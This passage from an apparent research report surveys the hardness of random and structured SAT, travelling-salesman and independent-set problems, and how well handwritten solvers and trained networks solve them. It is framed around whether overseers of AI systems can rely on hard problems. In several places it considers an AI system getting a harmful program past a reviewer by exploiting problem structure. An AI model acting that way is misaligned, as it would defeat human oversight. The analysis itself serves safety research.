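Step 2 is the core of the method. To update the survey of the clause "a or b or c" for a, the program needs the probability that b must be false and the probability that c must be false. Suppose b appears in two other clauses. One contains b and has a survey of 0.4 for it, so it requires b to be true in 40 per cent of clusters. The other contains "not b" and has a survey of 0.5, so it requires b to be false in 50 per cent. If the two requirements are independent, the probability that only the second holds is (1 − 0.4) × 0.5 = 0.3. Both hold with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. No solution can meet both, so the program discards this case and divides 0.3 by the remaining 0.8, which gives 0.375 for b. If the same calculation gives 0.2 for c, the new survey for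 a is 0.375 × 0.2 = 0.075.

The assumption of independence would be exact if the links between clauses and variables formed a tree. In a large random formula, most loops are long, so the assumption is nearly right around any one variable. No general proof guarantees that the surveys settle, but the method works well in practice. Parisi reports in *A backtracking survey propagation algorithm for K-satisfiability* that, in experiments with about a million variables, the method found solutions up to a ratio of about 4.252, in time that grows almost in proportion to the size of the formula. A formula of that size at that ratio has about 4,252,000 clauses, about 15,000 fewer than at the threshold.

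Crawford and Auton had stopped at 300 variables a few years earlier. The comparison isn't quite fair, because their program could also prove that a formula has no solution, which survey propagation cannot do, but an attacker normally needs only a solution. A security engineer who had seen only the backtracking curves would have expected formulas with 10,000 variables at r = 4.2 to withstand any attack, but a new heuristic would have broken most of them.

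A later version, described by Marino, Parisi and Ricci-Tersenghi (2015) in *The Backtracking Survey Propagation Algorithm for Solving Random K-SAT Problems*, can also release variables it has already set. It found solutions closer to the threshold than any other algorithm had, still in almost linear time. None of these solutions had frozen variables. Marino and colleagues take this as support for the conjecture that linear-time algorithms can find only unfrozen solutions, which would mean they cannot find solutions in any region where all solutions contain frozen variables. More recently, *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2026) estimated the ratios up to which various algorithms succeed as formulas grow. A classical algorithm called FMS reached the highest ratio, and the trained networks stopped succeeding at much lower ones.

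### A barrier with a proof

Clustering is a plausible reason why searches fail, but Gamarnik points out in *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (2025) that it never amounted to a proof. A related condition, the overlap gap property, does yield proofs. A random problem has this property if any two near-optimal solutions are either close together or far apart, never in between. *The Overlap Gap Property* (Gamarnik, 2021) illustrates this with random PARTITION.

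The property defeats stable algorithms, whose output changes only slightly when the input changes slightly. We can show this by drawing two independent formulas, turning one into the other a clause at a time, and running the algorithm on every formula along the way. The first and last formulas are unrelated, so the algorithm's outputs for them are far apart. Each replacement changes the output only a little, so some output along the way must be at an intermediate distance from the first. But if the gap also holds between solutions to different formulas in the sequence, no two solutions are at that distance, so the algorithm must have failed on at least one formula. A stable algorithm that almost always succeeds would not fail on any of them, so the gap rules out such an algorithm.

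Researchers have used arguments of this kind against several classes of algorithm:

- local algorithms, which choose each variable's value by looking only at its neighbourhood
- algorithms that compute their output with polynomials of low degree
- Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent with added noise
- Boolean circuits of limited depth.

Sometimes the resulting limit matches what algorithms can achieve. In large sparse random networks, local algorithms can find an independent set half as large as the largest one. The first overlap-gap argument showed that they can't exceed about 85 per cent of the maximum, and later work lowered that limit to 50 per cent.

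For k-SAT, the evidence of hardness is strong when k is large. Solutions exist up to about $2^k \ln 2$ clauses per variable, but the best algorithm proven to succeed reaches only about $2^k (\ln k)/k$. Guy Bresler and Brice Huang proved in 2021 that low-degree polynomials fail above roughly 4.9 times that algorithm's limit, and their result covers survey propagation with a limited number of rounds. These results apply in the limit of large k, so they don't conflict with survey propagation getting within 0.4 per cent of the satisfiability threshold on 3-SAT.

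An attacker can use an algorithm outside these classes, so the theorems are a weaker guarantee than average-case hardness. A problem can also have the overlap-gap property and still be easy. *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property* (2024) proves that the property holds for finding the shortest path between two points in a random network, a problem that route planners routinely solve.

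### Thresholds without hardness

Random XORSAT is the best-known example of why hardness shouldn't be inferred from the geometry of the solutions. Each clause of 3-XORSAT requires either an odd or an even number of its three variables to be true. Random instances have solutions up to about 0.918 clauses per variable, and from about 0.818 the solutions split into clusters that are far apart. Braunstein and colleagues note that mathematicians confirmed this picture for XORSAT while it was still a conjecture for 3-SAT. Local searches get stuck on these XORSAT instances as well.

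But schoolbook algebra solves every XORSAT instance. If an odd number of a, b and c are true and an even number of a, b and d are true, then adding the two statements cancels a and b and shows that exactly one of c and d is true. Gaussian elimination repeats this step to remove one variable after another, and it takes at most about $n^3$ operations for $n$ variables at any ratio of clauses to variables. The overlap gap doesn't rule out elimination, because elimination isn't stable. Changing one clause can change the answer for a large share of the variables. Any attacker who noticed the hidden algebra could break an overseer built on random XORSAT, even if experiments with local search had suggested it was secure.

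Hamiltonian cycles give another reason to doubt the inference, since they were one of the problems in which Cheeseman and colleagues had found their peak. *Many Hard Examples in Exact Phase Transitions* credits János Komlós and Endre Szemerédi with proving that round trips appear in a random network of n points when the average number of links per point reaches about ln n + ln ln n, or just under 9 for 1,000 points. Near that density, a network without a round trip almost always has a point with fewer than two links, which a program can spot at once. If every point has at least two links, a round trip almost certainly exists, and a polynomial-time algorithm published by Béla Bollobás, Trevor Fenner and Alan Frieze in 1987 almost always finds it. In 1998 Basil Vandegriend and Joseph Culberson repeated the experiment with a backtracking program that pruned its search better, and it easily solved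 every random network they tried, with up to 1,500 points, so the original peak was largely a product of the earlier program.

Even 2-SAT, which has two alternatives per clause and is in P, has a sharp threshold at exactly one clause per variable. Cheeseman and colleagues had reported that it has none, as their conjecture required. Kirkpatrick and colleagues cite proofs of the threshold from 1992 and conclude that phase transitions are not sufficient for hardness and may not be necessary either.

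Hard instances also occur away from the threshold. In *Random 3-SAT*, Coarfa, Demopoulos and colleagues held the clause ratio fixed and measured how running time grew with the number of variables for three solvers built on different principles.

| Solver | Method | Ratio at which growth turns exponential |
|---|---|---|
| GRASP | Backtracking that records the causes of conflicts | about 3.8 |
| CPLEX | Integer programming | about 3 |
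| CUDD | A compact diagram of all solutions | between 0.1 and 0.5 |

All three solvers began to need exponential time at clause-to-variable ratios well below 4.26, and CUDD's running time did not peak there. Above that threshold, formulas become easier as clauses are added, but backtracking solvers still need exponential time at any fixed ratio, because any proof they could construct to show that a formula has no solution is exponentially long. In *Easy Problems Are Sometimes Hard* (1994), Gent and Walsh found occasional extraordinarily hard formulas in a region where nearly all formulas have solutions. Crawford and Auton looked for such formulas in random 3-SAT and found none, which suggests that they depend on the distribution or on the solver.

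### Choosing the instance

An overseer that can choose its own instances can draw formulas near r = 4.26 with as many variables as it likes, as researchers now do to test neural networks and language models. Survey propagation might still solve some of these formulas, and the overseer would not know which ones have solutions. It can avoid the second problem by planting a solution in each formula, as long as a program can't recover that solution by counting literals.

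The larger difficulty is that overseers seldom choose the instance. When a developer looks for datasets that would rig a leaderboard, the instance comes from the scores of existing models, and nothing pushes those scores towards a critical value. Crawford and Auton warn against applying their figures beyond random formulas. A scheduling problem written as a formula may well have its own crossover point, but the clause ratio there probably has little to do with 4.26. They justify studying random formulas by arguing that real problems have regularities and symmetries, and that what remains once an algorithm has exploited these should look random. But an attacker may be able to succeed by exploiting the regularities alone.

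Attackers can also often make their own problem easier. Crawford and Auton observe that people who can't solve a practical optimisation problem exactly accept a worse solution, which moves the problem into the easy region with many solutions. An AI system trying to get one harmful program past a reviewer is in a similar position if many programs would serve its purpose. A reviewer who wants to be certain that a design contains no flaw has to prove that a formula has no solution, which survey propagation cannot do.

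## Why do solvers succeed on large structured instances?

Engineers who verify computer chips regularly need to prove that a formula has no solution. They write a formula that has a solution exactly when a circuit can reach a forbidden state within, say, 50 steps, so a proof that there is no solution shows that the circuit can't reach that state in those 50 steps. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh, 2026) reports that solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables from hardware verification, software analysis and planning. Much smaller random formulas can be too hard for the same solvers. *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (Zulkoski, Martins and colleagues, 2017) compared industrial formulas with random ones, but had to take the random ones from the 2007 and 2009 solver competitions because the recent ones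 were too difficult.

### Learning from conflicts

Most of these programs use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which dates from the mid-1990s. Like the older backtracking programs, a CDCL solver sets variables one at a time until a clause fails. It then works out why the clause failed and adds the reason to the formula as a new clause. The following formula adapts an example from *On Enumerating Short Projected Models* (2021) to five variables:

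- C1: not a or b
- C2: not c or d
- C3: not b or not c or not d
- C4: c or d or e

A run might go like this.

1. The solver decides to make a true. C1 now has only one alternative left, so b must be true as well. This forced step is called unit propagation.
2. It decides to make e false, and nothing follows from that yet.
3. It decides to make c true, and C2 forces d to be true. Now b, c and d are all true, so C3 fails. This is a conflict.
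4. The solver analyses the conflict. C3 failed because b, c and d were true, but d was true only because c was. So b and c can't both be true.
5. It adds this as a learned clause, "not b or not c".
6. It jumps back. The choice of e played no part in the conflict, so the solver undoes its second and third decisions together. Since b is still true, the learned clause forces c to be false.
7. It makes e false again, C4 forces d to be true, and every clause is satisfied.

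Step 4 uses a rule called resolution. C2 contains d and C3 contains "not d". Whichever value d has, one of the two clauses must be satisfied by one of its other variables, so the solver can join the remaining parts of both into one new clause. It keeps resolving until only one variable in the new clause was set after the latest decision. Here that variable is c, so the learned clause forces a value for c as soon as the solver jumps back.

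Plain backtracking would have done just as well on such a small formula. But suppose the solver had set 20 irrelevant variables between a and c, and that making c false also led to a dead end. Plain backtracking could then run into the same conflict once for each of the $2^{20}$ (about a million) settings of those variables, whereas a solver with the learned clause would run into it only once.

Solvers also restart periodically, undoing all their decisions but keeping the learned clauses. They usually begin again with variables that took part in recent conflicts. They also delete learned clauses that seem unhelpful, since every extra clause slows propagation. If a conflict arises when no decisions are in force, the formula has no solution. The learned clauses, in the order they were learned, then form a proof that another program can check.

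### What solvers can handle

The annual SAT Competition tests solvers on formulas that the organisers choose to be challenging. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, by Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025), covers that year's 400 formulas. The 2026 figures come from *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), by SAtRes, a research group in Karlsruhe that entered the winning parallel solver.

| Year and track | Time limit per formula | Solved by the winner |
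|---|---|---|
| 2025, sequential | 5,000 seconds | 327 of 400 |
| 2025, parallel | 1,000 seconds | 337 of 400 |
| 2026, sequential | 5,000 seconds | 276 |
| 2026, parallel (32 cores) | 1,000 seconds | 300 |
| 2026, cloud (800 cores) | 200 seconds | 301 |

The lower counts don't mean that solvers got worse. The SAT Competition's organisers change the formulas every year, and its *Competition Tracks* allowed for 300 to 600 of them in 2026. In the last two rows, the cloud solver had five times as much total processor time as the parallel one but solved only one more formula. Formulas that aren't solved in the first few minutes tend to stay unsolved even with much more computing power.

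Travelling-salesman solvers use other methods and have had similar success. The largest tour proved to be the shortest possible visits 85,900 points in a chip design from Bell Laboratories, according to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*. The proof took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines in 2005 and 2006. The largest such tour that uses real road distances, solved in 2025, visits 81,998 bars in South Korea. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* puts the number of possible tours at roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeroes.

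Finding the Korean tour was much easier than proving it optimal. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* reports that within an hour of receiving the data, Keld Helsgaun, who wrote the leading heuristic program for the problem, had a tour 0.09 per cent longer than the optimum. By the next day he had merged 47 tours into one that was optimal, though nobody knew this for another two months.

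The proof used linear programming, which lets a solution use a fraction of a road rather than all or none of it. This makes the problem easy to solve and gives a length that no real tour can beat. The researchers raised this lower bound by adding rules that every real tour obeys, and split the problem into cases until the bound matched the length of Helsgaun's tour. The computation took about 44 years of processor time. An attacker who only needed a short route would have stopped after the first hour or day.

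Size was a poor predictor of difficulty here too. Solving a tour of 57,912 Dutch monuments in 2021 required 386,025 cases, while the larger Korean tour required only 2,121. For the Korean tour, the researchers had changed their strategy to reduce the number of cases, but they say they can't rule out that they were lucky with this instance.

### Key variables, communities and lucky runs

The most influential explanation for solvers' success is that setting a few variables can make the rest of the problem easy. *Backdoors To Typical Case Complexity* (Williams, Gomes and Selman, 2003) starts from a fast "sub-solver", such as unit propagation, that solves some formulas and returns no answer for others. A backdoor is a set of variables for which some setting leaves a formula that the sub-solver can satisfy. In a strong backdoor, every setting leaves a formula that the sub-solver can either satisfy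 or prove unsatisfiable. A logistics-planning formula with 6,783 variables had a backdoor of 12 variables, and an adder-circuit formula with 8,704 variables had a backdoor of 53.

Twelve variables have only 4,096 settings, so anyone who knew the backdoor could solve the logistics formula at once. Finding it is hard, because there are about $2 \times 10^{37}$ ways to choose 12 variables out of 6,783. Williams and colleagues prove that the search is still fast if the backdoor has no more than about log n variables and the solver has a good heuristic for picking them. Whether real solvers have such a heuristic has to be tested by experiment.

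Backdoor size explains little of the variation in solving time. Zulkoski's group collected about 7,000 formulas and tested how well various measures could explain a leading solver's running time. On industrial formulas, backdoor size together with the numbers of variables and clauses explained about 4 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of running time. This figure is rough, because the group could compute backdoor size for only about a quarter of these formulas, and a backdoor of this kind exists only if the formula has a solution. A variant that takes clause learning and restarts into account explained 14 per cent.

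A second possible explanation is that the variables in industrial formulas form communities, and a solver might be able to deal with one community at a time. Two variables are linked if they share a clause, and a community is a group of variables with many links inside it and few to other groups. Formulas from real systems usually have such communities, presumably because engineers build systems from modules. The usual measure of this structure, modularity, is close to 1 when the communities are well separated. Zulkoski and colleagues found an average modularity of 0.75 for industrial formulas and 0.14 for random ones.

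Modularity distinguishes industrial formulas from random ones, but it does little to distinguish easy industrial formulas from hard ones. Together with the number of communities and the size of the formula, it explained 6 per cent of the variation in solving time. Communities also can't be enough to make a formula easy. A formula made by combining 20 hard random formulas of equal size, with no variables in common, has a modularity of at least 0.95, yet solving it means solving all 20.

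The third explanation is that solvers can restart to escape unlucky runs. Many solvers make choices at random, and their running times on a single formula can vary enormously. Carla Gomes, Bart Selman and others found that these times are often heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely long runs are common enough to dominate the average. Suppose one run in ten finishes within a second and the others take a year. A solver that never restarts will probably take a year, but one that restarts every second will take about ten seconds on average. Small backdoors would produce this pattern, because a run would be short only if it happened to set the key variables early.

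Restarts only help if a formula has short runs, and the theory of heavy tails doesn't predict which formulas do. Random formulas above the satisfiability threshold, for example, have none. Modern solvers also behave less neatly than the theory describes. For *Too much information* (2022), Krüger, Lorenz and Wörz let a solver finish a formula, added random selections of its learned clauses to the original formula, and ran it again. The average run became much slower on a surprising number of formulas, even though the extra clauses should have given the solver a head start. The running times also had several separate peaks, perhaps because the extra clauses helped some runs and hindered others.

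Zulkoski's group reported no combination of measures that explained more than 29 per cent of the variation in difficulty among industrial formulas. But for the about 5,000 of their formulas that came from one software-testing tool, the numbers of variables and clauses alone explained 84 per cent. Difficulty can therefore be quite predictable within one source, even though nobody has found a measure that works across sources.

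### A test on 766 circuits

Competition results can't show how solving time grows with formula size, because each formula has one size. *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measures this growth on 766 circuits from a hardware-verification benchmark, using up to 100 formulas per circuit that test whether it could go wrong at step 1, step 2 and so on. With a clause-learning solver, curves fitted to the solving times showed linear growth for 333 circuits, polynomial growth for 268 and exponential growth for 148, with 17 unclassified. With a plain backtracking solver, growth was linear for only 169 circuits and exponential for 236, so clause learning makes a large difference but doesn't prevent exponential growth on every circuit.

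These labels describe the best fit over a limited range and may not hold for larger formulas. But all the formulas came from the same tool and benchmark, which makes them a good test of the explanations. The clause ratio, which is so important for random formulas, was about the same for linear and exponential circuits. Both kinds also had high modularity and small treewidth, a measure of how far a formula's network of variables is from being a tree. One circuit, 6s54, was linear at even-numbered steps and exponential at odd-numbered ones, and the researchers have not yet explained why.

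Their own candidate is the "proofdoor". Suppose a solver has shown that a circuit is safe for ten steps. To go on, it doesn't need everything it learned about those steps, only what they imply about the state of the circuit at the end of the tenth. A proofdoor divides a formula without solutions into chunks, here one per step, with a summary of this kind after each chunk. Singh and colleagues prove that the formula then has a resolution proof of size at most proportional to

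$$n \cdot 3^{\,w+s} \cdot k \cdot c,$$

where n is the number of variables, k the number of chunks, c the largest number of clauses in a summary, w a measure of how tangled each chunk is, and s the largest number of clauses from the previous summary that any clause in the next one depends on. If w and s grow no faster than log n, then $3^{w+s}$ is only polynomial in n. The proof is short as long as k and c are at most proportional to n.

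The evidence so far is encouraging but patchy. Zhang's team computed one natural choice of summaries for 60 of the linear circuits, and in 41 of them the solver had built these summaries up in order. It did so in only 3 of the 28 exponential circuits they could examine, but the check ran out of time on another 24 of those. The theorem about solvers also assumes an idealised one that always makes the right next decision. And proofdoors apply only to formulas without solutions, whereas the formulas an attacker cares about usually do have solutions.

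No accepted theory explains why solvers succeed. Singh and colleagues conclude that none of the earlier measures both fits real formulas and guarantees short proofs. Proofdoors may do both for some kinds of circuit, but the research group that proposed them also ran the test. Finding a small proofdoor is itself NP-hard, and an overseer couldn't use the measure to certify in advance that a problem is hard.

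### Pigeons and ciphers

Some small formulas are provably hard for CDCL solvers. The pigeonhole principle says that 21 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only 20 holes. A formula that requires them to has 420 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. It has 21 clauses that give every pigeon a hole and 4,200 that stop two pigeons from sharing one. People can easily see that it has no solution, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that even the shortest resolution proof of this grows exponentially with the number of holes. A CDCL solver's learned clauses form a resolution proof, so no choice of decisions, restarts or deletions can avoid the exponential growth. Small puzzles of this type in the SAT Competition are often harder for solvers than industrial formulas many times their size.

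However, Haken's theorem applies only to resolution. Swapping two pigeons leaves the pigeonhole formula unchanged, so a program can detect this symmetry and add clauses that rule out all but one of the equivalent arrangements. The formula then has a short proof. The 2026 main track winner combined a CDCL solver with a symmetry-breaking tool called Satsuma, and the group in Karlsruhe used the same tool in its winning parallel entry. An overseer that had relied on Haken's theorem would have been protected only against attackers using resolution, much as random XORSAT is hard for local search but not for Gaussian elimination.

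Solvers have had less success against ciphers. If an attacker has one message in both plain and encrypted form, finding the 128-bit key of the widely used cipher AES can be written as a formula with only a few tens of thousands of variables, far fewer than in many formulas from chip verification. Solvers can recover the key when AES is reduced to a few of its ten rounds of scrambling, but not from the full version.

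The AES formula is also the clearest counterexample to the idea that a small backdoor makes a formula easy. The 128 key bits are a strong backdoor, because once they are set, unit propagation works out everything else. In an encoding with 30,000 variables, they make up about 0.4 per cent of the total, a smaller share than the backdoor in the adding-circuit formula. But 128 bits have about $3 \times 10^{38}$ settings, and AES is designed so that a partly correct key reveals nothing useful.

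### When the attacker's problem has structure

An attacker's problem will usually resemble the chip formulas more than the random ones. When an attacker tries to get a flawed program past a reviewer, the instance comes from the program and the reviewer's tests, which people or AI systems designed in modules. Data that nobody designed can also have structure that helps solvers. Bars cluster in towns and roads link neighbouring places, so a good tour mostly joins nearby bars. Standard solvers also coped with the leaderboard scores, which nobody designed.

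Not every such attack is easy. Growth was exponential for about one in five of the circuits, and an attacker stuck with one of those would be unlikely to succeed on large instances. But the overseer can't tell from the obvious features of a formula which kind it has, and an attacker who can choose among many targets will choose one where growth isn't exponential.

The best available check is to generate instances of the overseer's own problem from the real source, at increasing sizes, and time the strongest solvers on them, as Zhang and colleagues did for circuits. Testing random formulas of the same size would be badly misleading. Even the right test covers only the solvers used in it, and a new preprocessing tool, or a solver that an AI system writes for this one source, could change the result.

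An overseer could try to hide the structure by shuffling the formula. Zhang's team shuffled the clauses of the linear circuits' formulas and the order of the alternatives within each clause, and very occasionally swapped true and false. The underlying problem stayed the same, but solving took more than eight times as long on average, apparently because solvers had been benefiting from the order in which the verification tool wrote things down. Shuffling would therefore slow an attacker who sees only the shuffled formula, but an attacker who knows where the formula came from can write it out again in the original order. Other attackers may be able to reconstruct the structure. According to SAtRes, Johannes Fichte and colleagues presented work at a workshop in Lisbon in July 2026 on using AI agents to recover a problem's original model from its list of clauses alone.

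## How well do trained neural networks solve hard problems?

People spent decades writing the heuristics in today's solvers, from clause learning to Helsgaun's program for the travelling salesman problem. Neural combinatorial optimisation tries to obtain similar heuristics by training neural networks on many instances of a problem. *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counted 344 such methods for routing problems alone. If this training worked well, an attacker could get a good heuristic for almost any target without anyone studying the target first. So far, most trained networks do worse than the best handwritten programs, and some do worse than rules that can be stated in one sentence.

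### How the networks produce solutions

Some networks build a solution piece by piece. To plan a round trip through a list of cities, the network takes the cities' coordinates and the tour so far, and gives each unvisited city a probability of coming next. Reinforcement learning adjusts these probabilities without solved examples. In POMO, a widely used method from 2020, the network builds many tours of the same cities from different starting points. If these tours average 10 kilometres, training makes the choices in a 9-kilometre tour more probable and those in an 11-kilometre tour less probable. After a few million instances, the network usually builds a fairly short tour at the first attempt.

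Other networks score every part of a solution at once. For a tour, they output a "heatmap", which gives each pair of cities a probability that the best tour joins them directly. These probabilities rarely describe a valid tour, so a simple decoder adds the highest-scoring links one at a time and skips any that would give a city a third link or close a loop before every city is included. Diffusion models produce the heatmap gradually. To train one, researchers write an optimal tour as a table of ones and zeros, flip entries at random until only noise is left, and teach the network to undo the flips. Given new cities, the network starts from random entries and removes the noise.

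This kind of training rewards a tour for resembling the best tour rather than for being short. Song, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *CADO*, compared the two measures on 100-city tours from a leading diffusion model. The number of wrong links in a tour was almost unrelated to its excess length, and the training loss explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in excess length. One wrong link can force a long detour, while a tour with many wrong links can be nearly as short as the best one. To fix this, they continue training the diffusion model by reinforcement learning on the length of the decoded tour.

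A network can also train directly on the quantity it should optimise. Take the independent-set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a graph with no link between any two of them. The neural network gives each point i a number $p_i$ between 0 and 1, and training minimises

$$-\sum_{i} p_i \;+\; P\sum_{\text{links } ij} p_i\,p_j.$$

The first sum lowers the total for each chosen point, and the second raises it for each link with both ends chosen. With P = 2, choosing two linked points contributes −2 + 2 = 0, while choosing only one contributes −1, which is lower and so better. The formula is smooth, so ordinary gradient methods can minimise it without solved examples. Rounding the numbers to 0 or 1 then gives a set of points, and a final step repairs the set if it still contains linked points.

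For problems with more complicated rules, rounding often gives an invalid solution. *Fast Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Parallel Oracles* (Soleymani, Karalias and colleagues, 2026) avoids rounding. Its neural network produces several lists of scores, and for each list a conventional algorithm finds the valid solution with the highest total score. If the task is to choose k points, for example, the algorithm takes the k points with the highest scores. Training adjusts the network to improve a weighted average of these solutions' values. In use, the method returns the best solution. The experiments included graphs with millions of points.

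### Routing on familiar and unfamiliar maps

Researchers usually train and test routing networks on cities scattered uniformly at random over a square. Ba and colleagues ran this test and a harder one, with 228 benchmark tours that include national maps and chip designs. There, each method had to use a single trained model for all tours and take the most probable choice at every step, without extra search. The table gives average optimality gaps, the percentage by which a tour is longer than the best one known.

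| Method | Uniform, 1,000 cities | Benchmarks, under 1,000 | Benchmarks, 1,000 to 10,000 | Benchmarks, 10,000 to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LKH-3 (Helsgaun's program) | reference | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| DRHG (network that rebuilds parts of a tour) | 0.42 | 0.10 | 1.46 | 4.46 |
| L2R (network that adds city by city) | 4.49 | 5.89 | 9.22 | 8.52 |
| BQ (network that adds city by city) | 2.29 | 5.00 | 19.03 | 52.00 |
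| GenSCO (network that scores all links) | 0.03 | 14.56 | 35.46 | 35.17 |
| Random insertion | 13.10 | 10.60 | 15.32 | 16.37 |
| Nearest neighbour | 25.02 | 25.29 | 26.66 | 25.01 |

Random insertion takes the cities in random order and puts each one where it lengthens the tour least. It needs no training, yet it beat BQ and GenSCO on benchmarks with more than 1,000 cities. The averages for those two networks also overstate their performance because they exclude failures such as running out of memory. BQ completed only 4 of the 50 largest tours, and GenSCO completed 25. GenSCO did worse on the benchmarks than on the uniform test partly because it was allowed to improve its tours with a simple local search only in the uniform test.

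The networks that performed best are still useful when time is short. On the largest tours, L2R took about two and a half minutes on average, while LKH-3 took about four hours to reach its best result. An attacker who can accept a tour 8.5 per cent too long might prefer L2R.

Some of the reported wins over handwritten programs depend on which program the researchers chose for comparison. In vehicle routing, several vehicles of limited capacity deliver to customers from one depot. The usual comparison is with hybrid genetic search (HGS), which combines pairs of good solutions and improves the results by local search. On the six largest vehicle-routing benchmarks, a network called SIL beat HGS, with an average gap of 7.40 per cent against 7.86. But AILS-II, a handwritten program that papers on neural methods rarely include, had a gap of 1.58 per cent in a similar amount of time.

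Uniformly random cities also give a network little to exploit. *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers* (Thyssens, Sentanoe and colleagues, 2025) imitated a delivery company that serves many of the same customers every week. It fixed a map of up to 10,000 customers and drew from it both the training problems and new test problems, with 100 customers each. On one map with partly clustered customers, a trained method called SGBS found vehicle routes 4.2 per cent shorter than those of HGS when each had 50 seconds per problem. HGS did better on average on the other six vehicle-routing maps. On tours for a single traveller, no network beat LKH-3 by more than 0.01 per cent.

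The 4.2 per cent is hard to reconcile with other results. A network can beat HGS by that much only if HGS's routes are at least 4 per cent longer than necessary, but in Ba and colleagues' tests HGS came within 0.29 per cent of the best known solutions on 99 benchmarks with fewer than 1,000 customers. It is also unclear whether recurring customers explain the result. Thyssens and colleagues also trained three of the methods on fresh maps of the same general type, and training on the fixed map gave better results in only 13 of 24 comparisons. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that networks do best on a narrow, repetitive source of instances. The idea is still plausible, and it matters for oversight because an attacker's instances often come from such a source.

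### The dispute over graph neural networks

In 2022 Martin Schuetz, Kyle Brubaker and Helmut Katzgraber of Amazon published a "physics-inspired" graph neural network in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. A graph neural network keeps a list of numbers for each point of a graph and repeatedly updates it using the lists of neighbouring points. Theirs minimised the formula for independent sets given above and handled graphs with a million points. They reported that it matched or beat existing solvers, but for independent sets they compared it with only one other algorithm. That algorithm's running time grew almost as the cube of the number of points, and they reported its results only for graphs of up to 500 points.

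*Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms* (Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi, 2022) compares the network with a much simpler greedy rule. The rule chooses a point with the fewest remaining neighbours, deletes it and its neighbours from the graph, and repeats. On random graphs in which every point has five links, it found sets about 6 per cent larger than the network did. Running on a laptop, it was more than 10,000 times faster than the network on graphs with a million points.

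Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi also thought the graphs were too easy to be a useful test. Simulated annealing, which makes random changes and accepts harmful ones less often over time, reached about 98 per cent of a theoretical upper bound, and the true optimum is probably near 99 per cent of that bound. They proposed testing on graphs with more than 16 links per point, where large independent sets form separate clusters, much as solutions do in random 3-SAT.

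In *Reply to: Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms* (2023), Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber objected that sparse random graphs favour greedy rules and don't resemble real networks, which have hubs. With a different architecture and a larger penalty P, their method reached 94.7 per cent of the upper bound on graphs with three links per point, level with the greedy rule. They also replaced the slow final check, and the running time then grew more slowly than the number of points. They expected neural networks to do better on dense graphs. They made the same argument in *Reply to: Inability of a graph neural network heuristic to outperform greedy algorithms* (2023), which answers a similar comment by Stefan Boettcher.

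The improved results show that the original network performed poorly for a network of its kind. But they only match the weakest reasonable baseline, since simulated annealing had reached 98.4 per cent on the same type of graph.

*Unrealized Expectations* (Wu, Zhao and Arora, 2025) has since tested the argument about dense graphs more fairly and with newer methods. It varied both the size and the density of random graphs and compared learned methods with the greedy rule and with KaMIS, a handwritten solver. KaMIS ran on one processor thread for up to 24 hours, while the learned methods had powerful graphics processors and up to 96 hours for training. The table gives the average size of the independent sets found by two of the learned methods. LwD uses reinforcement learning and did best of the learned methods overall, and DIFUSCO is a diffusion model.

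| Points | Links per point | Greedy rule | LwD | DIFUSCO | KaMIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 303.3 | 311.3 | 303.9 | 316.1 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 60.6 | 63.9 | 55.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 22.3 | 19.1 | 20.9 | 25.8 |
| 3,000 | 10 | 907.1 | 934.1 | 902.0 | 954.3 |
| 3,000 | 100 | 183.6 | 190.8 | 171.4 | 201.5 |

The learned methods looked worse on denser graphs. On the densest graphs in the table, both found smaller sets than the greedy rule, though LwD had not finished its planned training there or on the 3,000-point graphs with 100 links per point. Wu and colleagues also examined the order in which another learned method, LTFT, picks its points. They found that it behaves much like the greedy rule, so its training had mostly reproduced a simple heuristic. On graphs from Reddit discussions and scientific collaborations, nearly every method, including the greedy rule, came close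 to the best result. An attacker who faced graphs like these would not need a neural network or KaMIS.

The ranking is similar for satisfiability. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* compares two neural networks, NeuroSAT and QuerySAT, with FMS, a local search that repeatedly picks a violated clause and considers flipping one of its variables. The random formulas have 16 to 256 variables and either three (3-SAT) or four (4-SAT) alternatives per clause. Their ratios of clauses to variables lie on both sides of the satisfiability threshold for 3-SAT and mostly just below it for 4-SAT. Of the 3-SAT formulas known to have solutions, NeuroSAT solved 84 per cent, QuerySAT 92 per cent and FMS 99.98 per cent. For 4-SAT, the figures were 48, 67 and 95 per cent. FMS was also faster, averaging under 2 seconds on 3-SAT formulas with 1,024 variables and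 4.1 clauses per variable, compared with 15 seconds for NeuroSAT and 134 for QuerySAT.

The same benchmark includes a version of Schuetz and colleagues' network that colours graphs. With five colours, random graphs have valid colourings up to about 13.7 links per point. As the graphs grow, FMS keeps finding colourings up to about 13.0 links per point, but the network stops finding them at 11.4 or lower. These graphs are sparse, so the result doesn't show how the two compare on dense ones. The network is slow because it must train again on every graph. At 1,024 points it took an average of 108 seconds, while FMS took 0.02 seconds.

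The networks in this benchmark did better when the number of update rounds grew with the size of the instance. The overlap-gap theorems limit what graph neural networks can solve with a fixed number of rounds, because information then travels only a fixed distance through the graph. The theorems don't cover networks whose number of rounds grows with the graph, so a better network of that type might still succeed where the tested ones failed.

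### Larger instances and deliberate changes

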